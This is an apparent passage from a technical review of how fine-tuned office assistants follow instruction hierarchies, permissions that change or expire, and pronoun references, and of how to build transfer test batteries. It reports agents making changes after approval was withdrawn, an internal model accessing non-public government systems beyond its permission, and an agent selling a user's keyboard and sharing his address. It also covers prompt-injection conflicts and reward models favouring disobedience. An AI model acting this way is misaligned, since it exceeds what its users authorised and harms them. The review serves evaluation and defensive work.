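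| Revealing instructions, Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Revealing instructions, TensorTrust | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Granting access, TensorTrust | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The first dataset produced large gains, but the model still followed some user requests, such as one to check grammar. System messages in the training data had often set similar tasks. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed, which suggests it was using the type of task to decide which text to obey. Adding swapped examples to the training data made this cue unreliable and improved all four scores.

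The repaired model relied on position. Putting a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction cut accuracy in one test from 100% to below 50%, while putting them after it lowered accuracy much less. Inserting empty tokens before the instruction also lowered accuracy, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, so distance from the start mattered even when the added text had no meaning. An office assistant with this weakness might follow a payment limit in the first line of its system message but ignore it in the tenth.

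Wang and colleagues' second fix was to leave a gap in the position numbers between the system and user text, so that the first user token was numbered as if it came several hundred places later. With the first dataset, this helped Llama less than swapped examples did on three of the four tests and equally on the fourth. The comparison isn't exact, because the swapped dataset was also larger. Combining the gap with swapped examples made both Llama and Gemma less dependent on the start of the text, while accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two points of normal fine-tuning.

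Wang and colleagues prefer the gap because new data only removes shortcuts that a developer has already found. But the gap marks only the boundary between system and user text, so it wouldn't help an assistant distinguish the finance manager from a colleague if both write user messages. In these experiments, the model also never had to follow a user's instruction, which an office assistant routinely does.

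The evidence about confident wording comes from models without narrow fine-tuning. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) summarises earlier studies. In one, phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. In another, a note from a "verified source" made seven of eight models abandon 45% to 88% of their correct trivia answers. If every valid approval in a training set is a curt "Approved", fine-tuning could plausibly strengthen the tendency to defer to confident wording.

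### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers also train models directly on conflicts between instructions from different sources. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to teach OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank system messages above developer messages, developer messages above user messages, and all of these above tool results. (In this scheme, system messages come from the company that provides the model, and developer messages from whoever builds an application with it.) They define the ranking through a set B of responses that are still allowed. It starts with every possible response and shrinks as each role's instructions are considered in order of rank:

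Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i. If the developer message forbids payments above €2,000 and the user asks for a €6,000 payment, the sets don't overlap and the model ignores the user's request. If the user asks for a €500 payment, the sets overlap and the model should pay.

The training tasks were simple, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a program could check each response. A second model wrote the conflicting messages. Average performance on 16 benchmarks, some with tasks similar to the training data and some without, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. One internal test used conversations in which people had looked for weaknesses in earlier OpenAI models:

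| Conflict between | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The result for user messages is good evidence that training on artificial conflicts can carry over to more natural ones. The score for system and developer messages did not change, so a model can improve at one part of a ranking without improving at every part.

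Guo and colleagues also had to keep the model from learning to refuse whenever a request mentions something like a password. They added tasks where the request looked forbidden but the higher-ranked message allowed it, for example by stating that the password wasn't confidential. Without these tasks, the average score for resisting conflicting instructions was slightly higher, at 0.957 instead of 0.941, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who measured only resistance would have chosen the model trained without these tasks, despite its worse scores on the other two measures. Even with these tasks included, training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats from 0.71 to 0.66.

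Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, used LoRA and DPO to train models on an even more artificial task. The system message and the user message each told the model to transform the text of the other. For example, the system message might say to put the user's message inside tags, while the user message said to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should then add the tags. Programs produced the pairs of correct and incorrect responses for the 9,544 training conflicts.

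They tested the models on four benchmarks whose conflicts were unlike those in training, including misleading instructions in tool results. Their measure was

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict ÷ performance without one

The ratio of performance with conflicting messages to performance without them rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average performance without conflicts, across eight benchmarks, changed by +1.7 and −1.1 points, respectively. In some categories the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning the model did a task better when another message tried to interfere. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and suggest adding examples without conflicts.

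The examples used ordered pairs of instructions, so the same instruction could appear in either role, and the model couldn't succeed by preferring certain kinds of task. But the system message always came first. A model that learned to obey the first message would have done just as well in training, and probably also in many tests, since a user's request normally comes before the tool results it leads to.

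Laddha and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the text of each instruction the same while changing its position, its role or the label naming its source. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without written-out reasoning. None had been narrowly fine-tuned for the task. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, 23% to 63% did.

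Putting a policy in the system message gave it little protection. When later lines conflicted with a policy at the start of that message, every Qwen model followed the later lines most of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to follow a ranking, mostly obeyed the policy when they acted. But in tasks that involved tools or writing files, all the models followed the policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in a user message labelled as policy. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that obeyed one of the lines also flagged the conflict or hedged.

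Stating the ranking in the prompt may not help much either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites results from IHEval, one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used, in which models did much worse when instructions conflicted and stating the ranking helped little. IHEval also simplifies tool use. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), it gives the model prewritten tool calls and results instead of having it choose and run the tools itself.

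### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking of messages can settle some conflicts, but it doesn't record who owns which folder. Guo and colleagues describe tool results as untrusted, but the formula in *IH-Challenge*, applied literally, would let the assistant follow the sentence in Ines's forwarded email if no higher-ranked message conflicted with it. A developer could create a conflict by adding a system instruction such as "Share files only with the owner's consent". The model must then work out whether the owner has consented, and the ranking doesn't contain that information. A similar problem arises when the finance manager and the colleague both write user messages, because the ranking puts them at the same level.

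*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on permissions that are closer to grants. Each prompt gave a user's role, the tables and columns the user could read, and a question about the database. The model had to write a database query if the permissions covered everything the question needed, and answer "Access Denied" otherwise. The training data repeated questions under different roles, much like flip pairs, and about half the examples required a refusal.

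Klisura and colleagues used LoRA and SFT to train two models on data based on Spider, a collection of databases. They then tested the models on other Spider questions and on BIRD, which has larger databases and longer permission lists. The scores below are F1 for refusals, which combines precision P (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall R (the share of forbidden requests that the model refused) as 2PR/(P + R).

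| Model | Spider, untrained | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, untrained | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.663 |

Llama gained 0.165 on Spider but only 0.013 on BIRD. Mistral kept more of its improvement, gaining 0.334 on Spider and 0.111 on BIRD. The comparison is approximate, because the prompt told the models that weren't fine-tuned to reason briefly before answering, while the fine-tuned ones learned to give the answer alone.

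Even the better BIRD score is weak. If half the BIRD requests called for refusal, as in the training data, a model that always refused would have an F1 score of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1), slightly better than either fine-tuned model. More than four in ten of the fine-tuned models' refusals on BIRD were wrong. Some of the difficulty came from the longer permission lists. Between short and long lists, the fine-tuned Mistral's score fell from 0.77 to 0.55, and the score of a GPT model without this training fell from 0.81 to 0.63.

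A test that relies on obvious outsiders can also make such a model look better than it is. The models in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) rejected almost 100% of clearly unauthorised roles, but even the better methods caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches. For the office assistant, a manager who may read the price folder but not share it would be a much harder case than a stranger asking for the folder.

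### When approval changes during a task

Permissions in the database experiments stayed fixed, but a manager can withdraw approval while an assistant is preparing a payment. Santos-Grueiro's tests of notices, mentioned earlier, covered this situation. The five models in those tests had no narrow fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the results what training on a narrow set of approvals would change.

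The eighteen tasks required an agent to read a record, prepare a change and write it to a service. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In one version, the agent received no notice of this. In another, a notice came with the result of the preparation step. In a third, the agent received no notice but had a tool for checking the current status.

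In each version, each model had 36 runs that included a change. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority. It separates the runs without notice by whether the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change.

| Model | No notice, change hidden (22 runs) | No notice, change visible through tools (14 runs) | Notice (36 runs) | Status tool (36 runs) |
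|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 13 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

When the owner withdrew approval without notice, the agent had no way of finding out, so completing the task isn't evidence of whether it was willing to obey. When the change was visible, the agent could have found it by rereading the record, but it often didn't, even though the prompt had made the approval's conditions part of the rule.

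The unauthorised changes in the notice column have two different causes. Qwen made 12 of its 15 because it sent the preparation and the write together, before the notice could arrive, so at most three could be failures to follow a notice. Gemma made at least eight of its ten after the notice had arrived, so it did fail to follow notices, though it made far fewer unauthorised changes than in the version without them. A tester who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that Qwen failed to follow notices more often than Gemma.

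The status tool helped GPT most. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised changes fell from 25 without notice to two. Sonnet checked in only 12 runs, and its total fell from 30 to 22. It made no unauthorised changes when it received a notice, so it could evidently act on the information when it had it.

All the models except Qwen completed nearly every run in which the approval stayed valid, so they weren't avoiding mistakes simply by doing nothing. But the tasks were synthetic, and each model attempted each combination of task and conditions only once. Santos-Grueiro also built CommitGate, software that checks for one complete, current grant before a change takes effect.

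### Permissions in real products

An agent can exceed a permission that is still in force. Mint reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in September 2026, involving an internal model that was researching public statistics. The model had trouble finding the information and accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service. According to OpenAI, it acted in ways it had no permission for. Its permission to research public statistics didn't extend to the non-public parts of the service.

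Meta's agent Muse caused a different problem that month. The technology reviewer Matt Robb said it had accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and given the buyer his pickup address. He later realised he had set the agent's permission to "Always", but he had thought it would still ask him about offers. Meta said Muse hadn't breached its privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

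If Meta's account is right, the recorded permission was wider than the one Robb believed he had given, so training Muse to follow recorded permissions more reliably wouldn't have prevented the sale. A clearer prompt could have offered separate choices for replying to buyers, accepting offers and sharing an address, so that "Always" applied only to the actions Robb had in mind.

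## Working out what "it" and "that one" refer to

An assistant that has permission to cancel a meeting can still cancel the wrong one. Users often write "cancel it" or "move that one", and the assistant has to work out what they mean. Linguists call it coreference when two expressions refer to the same thing, as "it" and "the supplier call" may do.

### From a short phrase to a tool call

Suppose a user has two meetings on Thursday, a budget review at 10:00 and a supplier call at 14:00. The user writes "Swap the two", and the calendar tool confirms the change. The user then writes "Cancel the ten o'clock one". The assistant has to find the referent, the thing this phrase refers to.

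| Step | In this conversation |
|---|---|
| List the candidates | The budget review and the supplier call |
| Bind each to its properties | Budget review at 10:00, supplier call at 14:00 |
| Update them after tool actions | Budget review at 14:00, supplier call at 10:00 |
| Choose the referent | The supplier call |
| Ask if two remain plausible | No question needed, since only one meeting is now at 10:00 |

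An assistant that skips the update cancels the budget review. The update has to be based on the tool's result, not the user's request. If the calendar had returned an error, the budget review would still be at ten, and cancelling it would be correct.

The assistant then has to put the referent into a tool call. In an example from *MTU-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of tool use, a user asks the assistant to email Alex and then to schedule a meeting "with him". The correct call lists Alex as the participant. The conversation counts as a success only if every call in it is correct. Alex is the only person in this example, so a model that filled in the most recent name would also pass.

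If the assistant cancels the wrong meeting, a tester can ask it which meeting "the ten o'clock one" means. A wrong answer suggests that it failed to track the reference. If it correctly names the supplier call but its tool call contains the budget review, it probably understood the reference but failed to follow the instruction.

### The same "Cancel it" after the same two meetings

In the next example, the assistant tells the user that they have a budget review at 10:00 and a supplier call at 14:00. The user replies with one of the messages below, then writes "Cancel it".

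| User's earlier message | Correct action | Most recently named meeting |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll go to the budget review but not the supplier call" | Cancel the supplier call | Supplier call |
| "I won't go to the budget review, only the supplier call" | Cancel the budget review | Supplier call |
| "I only have time for one, the budget review or the supplier call" | Ask which one | Supplier call |

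The first two rows are a flip pair. A model that chooses the most recently named object cancels the supplier call in all three rows, which is correct only in the first.

The same model could score perfectly on narrow training data. Suppose every training conversation has the user ask when a meeting starts, get an answer and write "Cancel it". Only one meeting has come up, so picking the most recently mentioned meeting is always correct. Adding more meetings wouldn't expose this shortcut if the last one mentioned were always the one the user wanted to cancel.

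Real conversations may contain the same cue. In 1978, the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs showed that simple heuristics, such as how far a pronoun is from an earlier phrase in the sentence structure, correctly resolve many pronouns. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes this work and notes that Hobbs also found many cases that need knowledge about the world. A developer who trained a model on real office conversations might therefore have only a few examples in which recency gives the wrong answer.

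The flip pair doesn't rule out every shortcut either. A model could pass it by cancelling whichever meeting is closest to "not" or "won't". That model would fail on a message such as "I won't miss the budget review, but I'll skip the supplier call".

### What pronoun tests measure

For decades, researchers have used pronouns to test language understanding. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, described in 1972, moved blocks around a virtual world in response to typed instructions, so it had to work out which block a pronoun meant. In 2012, Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose original version had 273 problems. In one well-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small or too large. Changing "small" to "large" changes the meaning of "it" from the suitcase to the trophy. WinoGrande later provided thousands of similar problems, which crowdworkers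 wrote in a fill-in-the-blank format.

A model can solve some items of this kind from word associations alone. In "The nurse treated the patient because she was ill", for example, "ill" is more closely associated with "patient" than with "nurse", so a model could choose correctly without working out what happened. The trophy pair is less open to this shortcut because trophies and suitcases can both be small or large. Its deciding word is still in the same sentence as the pronoun, whereas in the "Cancel it" pair, the final messages are identical and the deciding information comes earlier.

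Porada examined how far such tests support general conclusions about coreference and found two main problems. First, datasets define coreference differently. The ACE dataset marks only references to certain kinds of thing, such as people, organisations and locations, while OntoNotes marks almost any noun phrase and even some verb phrases. Second, model rankings differ between tests. Methods that improved scores on one style of test didn't necessarily do so on another, and results across seven datasets often reflected differences in how each dataset defined and marked coreference.

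Even comparisons on a single dataset can mislead. Porada compared five coreference systems and found that most of the improvement reported over the previous five years disappeared after controlling for the underlying language model. A system's score may therefore depend more on its language model than on its method for resolving references.

Porada concludes that language models do well on standard tests but often fail when the context changes slightly. In one experiment, models judged how plausible an event was, a judgment that can help in working out what a word refers to. They could rate a person breathing as highly plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. The experiment used older models such as RoBERTa, so current assistants may not make this particular error.

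Testing the office assistant avoids some of the dispute over definitions, because testers can check the calendar to see which meeting the assistant cancelled. They still need to agree on which meeting the user meant, or that the message is unclear enough that the assistant should ask.

### How models bind objects to their properties

Binding means keeping track of which properties belong to which object. Researchers often study it by describing boxes and their contents. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) described seven boxes, each containing one object, to Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it, then asked what was in one of the boxes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

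| Model | Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with full fine-tuning | 0.82 |

Training on arithmetic improved a skill that the training data did not cover, and LoRA helped as much as full fine-tuning. To find out why, Prakash and colleagues looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) involved in the skill. They found that 72 heads were enough to reproduce Llama-7B's accuracy, and that the same heads recovered 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

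Some of these heads detected the position of the correct object and passed it to others in the set, which fetched the object from that position. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, Llama-7B became as accurate as those models. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. But the contents of the boxes never changed, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning makes models better at updating bindings.

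Position is a less reliable guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of linked items, such as people and the food they love. They ran each model on two prompts and copied its internal activity at the last token from the second run into the first. They chose the prompts so that each possible mechanism would produce a different answer.

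For example, the first prompt might pair Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ask about Tim. In the second prompt, Ann is in the second pair and loves pie, and the question is about her. After the copying, the model still has the first list but receives a signal from the second question.

| What the copied signal contains | What it selects in the first list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
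| A position | The second pair | Jam |
| The name in the question | Ann's pair | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer | The word "pie" | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items, position largely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of the Gemma model studied most closely, and the other two signals became more important. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the selected position, so an assistant reading a long calendar might confuse neighbouring meetings. However, these answers came from models whose internal activity had been altered, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary model would make that mistake.

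To study updating, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added a swap. In their example, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompt says to swap the items in R and S, then asks what R contains. A model could rewrite the whole list as soon as it reads the swap. Or it could keep the original list and look in a different place when the question arrives. If k is a box's place in the list, that redirection is

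ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, and ρ(k) = k for every other box

The question about R would therefore lead to the second place, where the model finds the sock.

The evidence favoured redirection. Oh and Demberg copied internal activity between runs and found that information about the sock went directly from the sock's first mention to the answer. If the model had rewritten the list, that information should have passed through an updated entry for box R. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to reach 0.89 accuracy, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

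If office assistants handle changes in the same way, the old binding of the budget review to ten o'clock remains available after the swap, and an assistant that overlooked the swap could retrieve it as easily as before. Oh and Demberg tested four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. None were narrowly fine-tuned for the task, so the study doesn't show whether narrow training weakens the redirection.

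### When a probe fails on new words

Researchers can also look for bindings with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used probes in *A Bag of Concepts?* to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words but reverse the roles.

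The tests used three models of 12 to 27 billion parameters and sentences about doctors and nurses, teachers and students, and drivers and passengers. In one test, the probe was trained and tested on the same pair of words. In another, it was trained on two pairs and then used to read roles for the third. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the sentence, familiar pair | 97.5–98.9% |
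| Probe at the end of the sentence, new pair | 28.3% |
| Probe at the word for the person, new pair | 59.4–64.4% |
| The models themselves, when asked about the roles | 79.0–99.0% |

The models could answer questions about who did what, so they must have had the information about roles in some form, even though the probe failed on new pairs when it read the activity at the end of the sentence. The probe did better when it read the activity at the word for the person, which suggests that the reading position affects the results.

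With two equally common roles, a probe that had found no information about roles should score about 50%. This one scored 28.3%, and reversing every answer would give 71.7%, so it seems to have found some information but applied it in reverse to the new pair. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to how they set up the probe.

A probe's success needs similar caution in interpretation, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. The 97.5–98.9% result also provides little evidence about whether the models represent roles the same way for all pairs. A probe trained only on the office assistant's budget reviews and supplier calls might fail on interviews even if the assistant handles them correctly.

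The format of an answer can also hide an ability. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) examined COGS, a benchmark in which small models translate sentences into logical formulas. Scoring required an exact match, including the variable numbers, which can be changed without affecting the meaning. Deleting a meaningless prefix from the variables raised a small model's score from 62.4% to 81.1% on one set of new sentences.

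A simpler format can also make a model look better than it is. Wu and colleagues criticise another version of COGS for representing "A zebra needs to walk" as a zebra needing a zebra to walk. The formula doesn't show whether both mentions refer to the same animal, so a model can get full marks without working that out. A calendar test would have the same weakness if it recorded only that the assistant had cancelled a meeting, not which one.

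### Asking which one

When two referents remain plausible, the assistant has to weigh the cost of a question against the risk of acting on the wrong object. Let p be the probability that its preferred referent is correct, L the cost of cancelling the wrong meeting and q the cost of asking. Asking is the better choice if

(1 − p)L > q

If a wrong cancellation is 20 times as bad as asking a question, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 0.95. It should ask less often when the user can easily undo a mistake.

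Training can improve such decisions. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* describes reinforcement learning with rewards weighted by uncertainty. This training raised accuracy on When2Call, a benchmark of decisions about tool calls, from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A separate method that chose questions without this training completed more of the ambiguous tasks than the alternatives and asked fewer questions.

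Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber (2025), in *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky*, used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to train six models on 5,000 conversations generated by their system, DiaFORGE. In each conversation, a simulated user starts with a vague request. The assistant sees the correct tool and up to five similar ones, and asks questions until it can identify the correct tool and fill in the missing details.

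The test had 119 tools from business areas outside the training data. A conversation counted as correct if the assistant's first call used the right tool and exactly the right details. The table gives results for Gemma-3-27B in live conversations with a simulated user. Each of the last three rows gives the results with one part of the method removed.

| Version | Correct | Unwarranted calls | No call |
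|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| DiaFORGE | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Without similar tools in training | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Without written-out reasoning | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Without checks on the training conversations | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The model learned less about telling tools apart than the rise from 0.21 to 0.89 suggests. The original model made no unwarranted calls, and nearly all its failures came from never calling a tool. Much of the gain could come from learning to finish the task.

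The third row is better evidence because Hathidara and colleagues kept the amount of training data the same but removed the similar tools and the questions needed to distinguish them. Accuracy fell to 0.63, and unwarranted calls rose from 0.03 to 0.18. Training on similar tools therefore seems to help a model choose between them, even when it hasn't trained on those particular tools.

These conversations tested how models handle similar tools and missing details, not pronouns. The tool descriptions stayed the same throughout a conversation, but what "it" refers to can change with each message. The simulated user always began with a vague request, so a model that asked a question every time would not be penalized. An office assistant trained this way might ask "Which meeting?" even when the user had just made the answer clear.

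Hathidara and colleagues also point out that the correct tool was always among the candidates in training, but it isn't always in real use. The models therefore got no practice in rejecting all the candidates. If the user writes "Cancel it" after someone else has already cancelled the meeting, the assistant should say that the meeting is no longer in the calendar instead of cancelling the next most likely one.

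## How a transfer battery is built and scored

Each study described so far tested one part of the office assistant's job, such as noticing that time has passed or choosing between similar tools. To find out whether a fine-tuned assistant follows its rules beyond the training examples, a developer needs a transfer battery, a fixed set of tests that is kept out of training and uses new wording, domains and facts. No published battery seems to cover expiry, authority and reference together, so the design below combines methods from narrower tests. Those tests show how a test can mislead a developer, but most of them used models without narrow fine-tuning, so their results don't predict how a fine-tuned assistant would score.

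### From a rule to pairs of tests

The first step is to write the rule as a function of the state, precisely enough for a program to compute the correct action. For example, the office assistant may send someone a link to a shared file only while the link works:

send if created ≤ now < created + 7 days and the owner has not revoked the link; otherwise ask the owner for a new link

The developer then chooses the facts, lets the program compute the action, and writes a conversation around them. Nobody has to read the finished conversation and judge which action is right.

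Writing the rule as a program can also expose gaps in it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a test of guardrails, which are models that approve or block an agent's actions before they run. The main part of the test has 50 operations, each in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186. Two separately written programs then reproduced the final labels for 198. The programs' strict reading of the rule gave no answer for the other two, which depended on who had issued an approval. A developer who finds such a case can clarify the rule or drop the case.

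The next step is to list the cues that went with the correct action in training. One easy way to find them is to train a simple classifier to predict the action from the last message alone, or from features such as the number of messages and the names of the tools. If the classifier does better than guessing, the training data contains a cue that the battery has to separate from the correct action. Suppose that requests for working links all began with "Send" in training, while requests for dead links began with a person's name. The battery should use both wordings for both working and dead links.

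| Last message | Request on 8 June | Request on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| "Send Dana the link to the price list" | Send it | Ask the owner |
| "Dana needs to see the price list" | Send it | Ask the owner |

Each row is a flip pair, and each column is a hold pair because the wording changes while the correct action stays the same. A model that sends the link whenever a message begins with "Send" gets two of the four items right, but it doesn't get both items right in any flip or hold pair.

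Researchers have used related tests for years. As Jing and colleagues recount, in 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which make small changes to test items to find where a model's decisions change. The same year, Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, which specifies how a model's answers should compare across related inputs. A hold pair uses the simplest such comparison, in which the answer should stay the same.

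Pairs can reveal a shortcut that ordinary scoring misses. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which an agent must decide whether to act, ask or refuse. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a three-line keyword rule, which matched the majority of human judges in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models' behaviour moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them.

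The two halves of a flip pair should differ only in the fact that changes the correct action. Pochampally reviewed 24 pairs that varied the stakes or whether an action could be undone, and found that 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Higher stakes made GPT-5.6 Sol 41.7 percentage points less likely to act across all the pairs about stakes, but 12.0 points less likely across the pairs that changed only the stakes.

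A developer should also check that the two halves of each pair give the model different inputs. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of histories in which the same later revocation removes a person's access in one history but not in the other. In one condition, GPT-5.6 saw only a short summary of each history, and the two summaries were identical in all 32 pairs. It made 32 of 64 decisions correctly and completed no pairs, and no other model could have done better with those summaries. With the full histories, GPT-5.6 completed 30 pairs.

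### Changing one thing at a time

A developer who changes the wording, the domain and the tools all at once can't tell which change caused a drop in the score. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test with this problem. It used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to write in a particular character, such as sarcastic or poetic, and measured how well a classifier could identify the character from the text. The classifier's average F1 across the characters was 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies, but 0.29 to 0.55 on emails that the same models wrote while working as tool-using agents. Guessing would score about 0.09.

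This test changed both the format and the setting, since the models wrote emails while working through a series of tool calls. After a reader pointed this out, a follow-up experiment left out the agent instructions and had the models just draft the email. Most of the drop came from the agent setting and some from the email format. The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may also have been worse at recognising a character in an email. That can't easily explain the larger part of the drop, since the follow-up drafts were emails too.

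The comparison shows that behaviour learned in chat can weaken when a model uses tools, although a character isn't a state-dependent rule. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar pattern. An extra stage of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected results on chat tests, but on agent tests the models with this training were indistinguishable from those without it. The office assistant's battery should therefore run the assistant with its tools.

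A test can be easy even when its subject is very different from that of the training data. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 combinations of training and test data for reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on programming answers chose correctly for 84% of questions about US history. The model did much worse on tests aimed at a suspected weakness. For example, after training on ordinary instructions, it often preferred a disobedient response if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. Larger models did better on big changes of subject, but on average did no better on the targeted tests.

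By analogy, the office assistant might easily handle a move from invoices to file links but struggle with an expired invoice approval that doesn't contain the word "expired". The list of training cues is therefore a better guide to useful tests than how different two domains look.

Clymer and colleagues also found that a training method could do well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data. On their 15 hardest combinations, LoRA had the highest accuracy on familiar data, at 94%, but only a small advantage over an untrained model on unfamiliar data. A method that used a direction in the model's internal activity scored 86% on familiar data, but its advantage over the untrained model on unfamiliar data was three times as large as LoRA's.

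The hardest change is to hold out a whole rule. The developer trains the assistant on two of the three rules, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each rule has been held out. The test prompt must state the held-out rule, since the assistant can't guess a company's policy. Success would suggest that the assistant has learned to check the relevant facts before acting, even when they differ from the ones it saw in training.

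### A battery of 120 pairs

A battery for the office assistant could use these domains:

| Rule | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Invoice approvals | Links to shared files |
| Authority | Sharing folders | Changing other people's meetings |
| Reference | Meetings | Draft emails |

With one familiar and one new phrasing, and ten flip pairs for each combination, the size is

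3 rules × 2 domains × 2 phrasings × 10 flip pairs = 120 flip pairs = 240 items

The developer needs only 60 scenarios for this, ten for each rule in each domain. Each scenario gives four items, as in the price list example, for a total of 240. These items contain 40 flip pairs for each rule and also 120 hold pairs. The flip pairs are split evenly, with 30 for each combination of familiar or new domain and familiar or new phrasing, so the developer can separate the effect of the domain from that of the wording.

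A developer can test the effects of tool names and conversation length by running ten familiar flip pairs for each rule twice more, once with the tools renamed and once with twenty unrelated messages between the deciding fact and the last request. This adds 60 flip pairs, each of which the developer can compare directly with its original. Varying both factors in every combination across the whole battery would quadruple it to 960 items.

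### Questions and checkers

The battery also needs questions that test tracking without requiring an action, such as "Does Dana's link work now?" The tester should ask these in a separate copy of the conversation, because answering them might prompt the assistant to check the link before acting. The answer must also determine which action is right, the condition that Li, Krishnan and Padman set out.

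A question such as "Should you send this link now?" is a poor substitute for either test. All ten models in Pochampally's study stopped to consult the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. How often a model chose to act also varied across five equivalent ways of presenting the same decision, by as little as 4.2 percentage points for one model and as much as 52.5 for another. Asking each tracking question in two wordings would show whether the format affects the answers.

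A program can score actions by comparing the outbox, calendar and payment records with what they should contain after the correct action. It should check that the assistant changed the right object and left everything else alone. Comparing only the text of the tool call may be too strict. Pochampally's exact matching of the details in each call counted fewer correct actions than human reviewers did. Running the checker on a few responses known to be right or wrong helps catch such problems early.

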